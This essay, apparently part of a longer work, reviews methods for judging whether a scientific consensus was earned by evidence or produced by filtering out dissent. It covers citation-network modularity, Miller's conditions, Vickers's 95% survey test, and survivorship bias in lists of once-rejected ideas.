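In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure agreement without relying on expert judgement. One of their examples is whether ultraviolet radiation causes cancer.

They searched for papers that combined words such as "solar" or "tanning" with words such as "melanoma", and recorded which papers cited which. They then examined this network over a moving window of years. For each window, a program sorted the papers into groups that mostly cited each other. A number called modularity measures how separate the groups are:

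modularity = (share of citations within groups) − (share expected if authors ignored the groups)

Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If authors cited papers without regard to camp, half of all citations would stay within a camp. If 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the camps merge and the share falls to 55%, modularity is 0.05. Network size also affects modularity, so Shwed and Bearman scaled it by the logarithm of the number of papers.

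In research on ultraviolet radiation, modularity started high, fell sharply and stayed low. Shwed and Bearman interpret this as a sign that researchers settled an early dispute and then moved on to new questions. They call this pattern a "spiral" and also found it in climate research. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they contrast it with smoking research in the 1950s, when researchers kept returning to old questions, and with research on autism and vaccines, where modularity stayed flat while scientists answered irrelevant criticism from outside.

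adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, used the method on a question before the US Supreme Court. Justice Scalia had said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms children. In a network of 19,430 publications, modularity fell from the mid-1980s and was low after the mid-1990s. Since low modularity doesn't reveal what people agree on, adams and Light also read the most cited papers, which mostly reported no difference between these children and others. Their search had picked up many irrelevant papers, such as studies of twins of the same sex. When they repeated the analysis on smaller and more relevant sets, agreement appeared somewhat later, but the pattern was similar.

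Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting communities through network data* (2012) that scientists sometimes cite a paper in order to attack it, so two hostile camps can look like one community. They also argued that the groups are usually specialised subfields, and that researchers who don't cite each other may work on different things. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the groups are for. They added that somebody would have to judge which citations are hostile, which would bring back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid.

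Later work supports the worry about subfields. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in HIV research generally rose over two decades, probably because the field became more specialised. It then dropped abruptly at about the time the two journals in the study began labelling articles by discipline. The new labels are unlikely to have settled any scientific disputes. A separate technical problem, according to *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, is that programs searching for the grouping with the highest modularity tend to find groups even in random networks.

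The method also can't distinguish a filtered consensus from an earned one. If every member of a losing camp retired without students, the division into camps would disappear from the network and modularity would fall, just as if the evidence had convinced them. The spiral pattern is at best a sign of health, because a field that keeps finding new questions resembles what Lakatos called a progressive research programme. But a field can also ask new questions based on a mistake.

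### Miller's three conditions

Miller treats the problem as one of explanation. Agreement is evidence of knowledge when knowledge explains it better than luck, shared bias or a decision to present a united front. He thinks knowledge is likely to be the best explanation if three conditions hold together, and the better a field meets them, the more its agreement is worth:

- The researchers share standards of evidence, a formalism and a basic account of what they are studying, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
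- Varied lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

Requiring shared standards limits what a field can claim. Miller argues that the consensus in quantum mechanics covers only the mathematics and predictions that the rival interpretations share.

Miller developed the other two conditions partly in reply to the philosopher Tucker, who required only that a large group agree without coercion and that its members share no bias or interest. Tucker considered it unlikely that many separate biases would all favour the same answer. Miller's counterexample is stomach ulcers, which doctors agreed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s were caused by excess acid. Most are caused by a bacterium. Three separate factors favoured the acid theory. An influential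 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to make his case, and he later shared a Nobel Prize with Robin Warren.

Such a coincidence is also less surprising if a consensus can include a few dissenters. If each of 100 researchers has a 95% chance of accepting a theory, for whatever reason, the chance that all 100 accept it is below 1%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

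To show why varied evidence isn't enough, Miller imagines several kinds of study that all find passive smoking harmless. The agreement would be impressive until we learned that tobacco companies had funded every study. Social diversity guards against such influences, including ones nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a drug trial balances unknown differences between patients.

These conditions are sensible, but a filtered field could meet them. If reviewers never fund the experiments that might contradict a theory, the field will have no contrary evidence to ignore. An outsider should therefore ask which experiments could have gone against the theory and whether anyone ran them. A field can also recruit men and women from fifty countries and still teach them all the same theory from the same textbook, so for this purpose diversity of training probably matters more than diversity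 of background.

Evidence can also look one-sided without any pressure on dissenters. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* examines how a claim can become accepted as fact when journals prefer positive results. Suppose 200 experiments test a false claim and 10 of them (5%) support it by chance. If journals publish all 10 positive results but only 2 of the 190 negative ones, 10 of the 12 published papers will support the claim. Following dissenters' careers would not reveal this problem, because it can occur even if nobody dissented.

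Solomon's standard is stricter than Miller's. She holds that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, is closer to Miller's second condition. Hawks reports in *consilience convergence and consensus* that Thorp thinks the word "consensus" misleads the public because it sounds like the result of a poll, when scientists mean that independent lines of inquiry have reached the same conclusion.

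### Vickers's 95% test

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a poll of scientists can be enough to identify a claim that will last as long as science does. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would have to call the claim a scientific fact, and their community would have to be large, international and diverse. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. He prefers a test based on opinion because, as *Second level evidence for future proof science* explains, the evidence for a major claim is often too vast and specialised for any one person to assess.

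This record is difficult to check because hardly anyone polled scientists before the late twentieth century. Nobody knows whether 95% of the world's stomach specialists in 1970 would have called the acid theory a fact. Anyone who defends the test has to argue that they would not have, or that they were not diverse enough, and risks deciding this only after learning that the theory was wrong. Even with a perfect record, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14% if 20 independent claims had met the standard long enough ago to be tested, or about 3% if 100 had.

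*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly all received a short email from someone at their own institution, with a link to a single statement that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They could choose from five degrees of agreement, which took about ten seconds, and 6,807 (34%) answered.

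That is a good response for an unsolicited survey, but it may be too low to test a 95% threshold. If 10% of a field doubts a claim and doubters are half as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey will show 94.7% agreement instead of 90%. The wording of the statement also affects the result. Coda Story reports that an earlier trial about whether grass is green produced nearly worthless data because scientists argued about whether colour is a property of objects.

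To protect respondents, the team recorded only each person's institution and broad field, left out any group of fewer than ten scientists, and deleted the codes that could have shown who had voted. This should encourage honest answers, but it also means nobody can link one person's answers from different years. A repeat of this survey could show agreement rising from 80% to 95% without showing whether anyone had changed their mind.

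The survey network, now called C-SCOPE, plans to track opinion over time and says that more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to join its 2024–27 phase. To separate persuasion from selection, it would need to follow some volunteers individually, including after they leave science.

### Trying the tests on three fields

A test that finds filtering everywhere is useless, so the table tries each test on quantum foundations in 1960, statistics in 1970 and human-caused climate change today. "Filtering" means the result points towards a filtered consensus, and "earned" means it points towards persuasion by evidence. E marks entries based on documented evidence, and J marks entries based mostly on judgement.

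| Test | Quantum foundations, 1960 | Statistics, 1970 | Climate change, today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Views at entry and later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Where dissenters went | Mixed (E) | Mixed (E) | Mixed (E) |
| Competent neighbours | Mixed (J) | Filtering (E) | Earned (E) |
| Communities that developed apart | Unknown | Filtering (J) | Earned (J) |
| Anonymous answers | Unknown | Unknown | Earned (J) |
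| After a shock | Filtering (E) | Mixed (E) | Earned (E) |
| Best arguments answered | Filtering (E) | Earned (E) | Earned (E) |

The cases differ most clearly in whether researchers answered the best arguments against the consensus. For about thirty years, physicists ignored Hermann's criticism of von Neumann's proof. Some also dismissed Bohm's theory as metaphysics, though others raised scientific objections. Frequentist statisticians argued with Bayesians in print from the 1930s on. In climate science, a National Academy of Sciences panel examined the criticisms of the hockey stick graph and accepted some of them.

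The shocks came after 1960 and 1970, so nobody could have used them at the time. Interest in quantum foundations revived in the 1970s, when classes shrank and the Bell tests began, which suggests that something had been holding the subject back. Bayesian methods spread after 1990 because computers made them practical, so we can infer little about social pressure from their spread. Climate science faced a challenge from a new instrument in the 1990s, when a satellite record compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer, two scientists sceptical of alarming forecasts, showed little warming. Other researchers found errors in the record, Christy and Spencer corrected them, and it then showed warming as well.

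People in neighbouring fields also reached different views in different cases. Codebreakers and election forecasters used Bayesian methods when they needed correct answers more than publications, though their problems may also have suited those methods unusually well. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the work of climate scientists, reanalysed the world's temperature records with a team funded partly by a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it.

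The remaining entries are weaker. Bruno de Finetti developed a version of Bayesian probability in Italy, largely independently of British and American statisticians. Soviet and American researchers had both predicted warming from carbon dioxide by the early 1970s, but they could read each other's papers. The "earned" entry for anonymous answers is based on surveys and reviews of published papers that found high agreement among climate scientists, not on a direct comparison of their public and private views.

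Tracing the dissenters gave a mixed result in each of the three fields, so it does not help tell these cases apart. Asking whether dissenters complain of unfair treatment would be even less useful, because they have complained in all three.

The table is biased because the history of quantum mechanics and statistics helped to suggest these tests, and anyone who fills in the entries knows how each dispute ended. A fairer trial would give the evidence to people who didn't know. The table can show that a test is useless, but not that the others work.

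### The rejected ideas nobody remembers

People often judge how well science treats dissent by looking at famous ideas that scientists first rejected and later accepted. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who had such ideas and found the list not very convincing. The first was Svante Arrhenius, who proposed that some substances split into electrically charged particles when they dissolve. He barely got his doctorate in 1884, but the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered him a post the same year, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1903.

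Even an accurate list could not give an error rate, because it includes only the rejected ideas that came back. Suppose a list names ten. If scientists had rejected 10,000 ideas and only those ten were right, their error rate would be one in a thousand. But the list would be the same if they had rejected only 100 ideas, including ten more good ones that never came back, and their error rate would then be one in five.

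The rejected ideas that later won acceptance are also unusual. Marshall could infect himself with a bacterium, and Hinton's team could enter a public contest. An equally good idea that needed a huge clinical trial or a new telescope would have been much less likely to win acceptance, so these successes may make exclusion look less permanent than it is.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing cases before they know the outcome. Kang and colleagues included subfields whether or not they later collapsed, and about 16% did. The 16% figure is not an error rate, because it depends on how sharp a fall counts as a collapse, and because each subfield started from published work by elite researchers.

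A funder could get closer to an answer by paying for a random sample of the proposals its reviewers rejected and comparing the results with those of the approved proposals. The sample would have to be large. If 2 out of 100 rejected proposals led to an important discovery, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The funder would still miss the ideas that researchers never submitted because they expected rejection.
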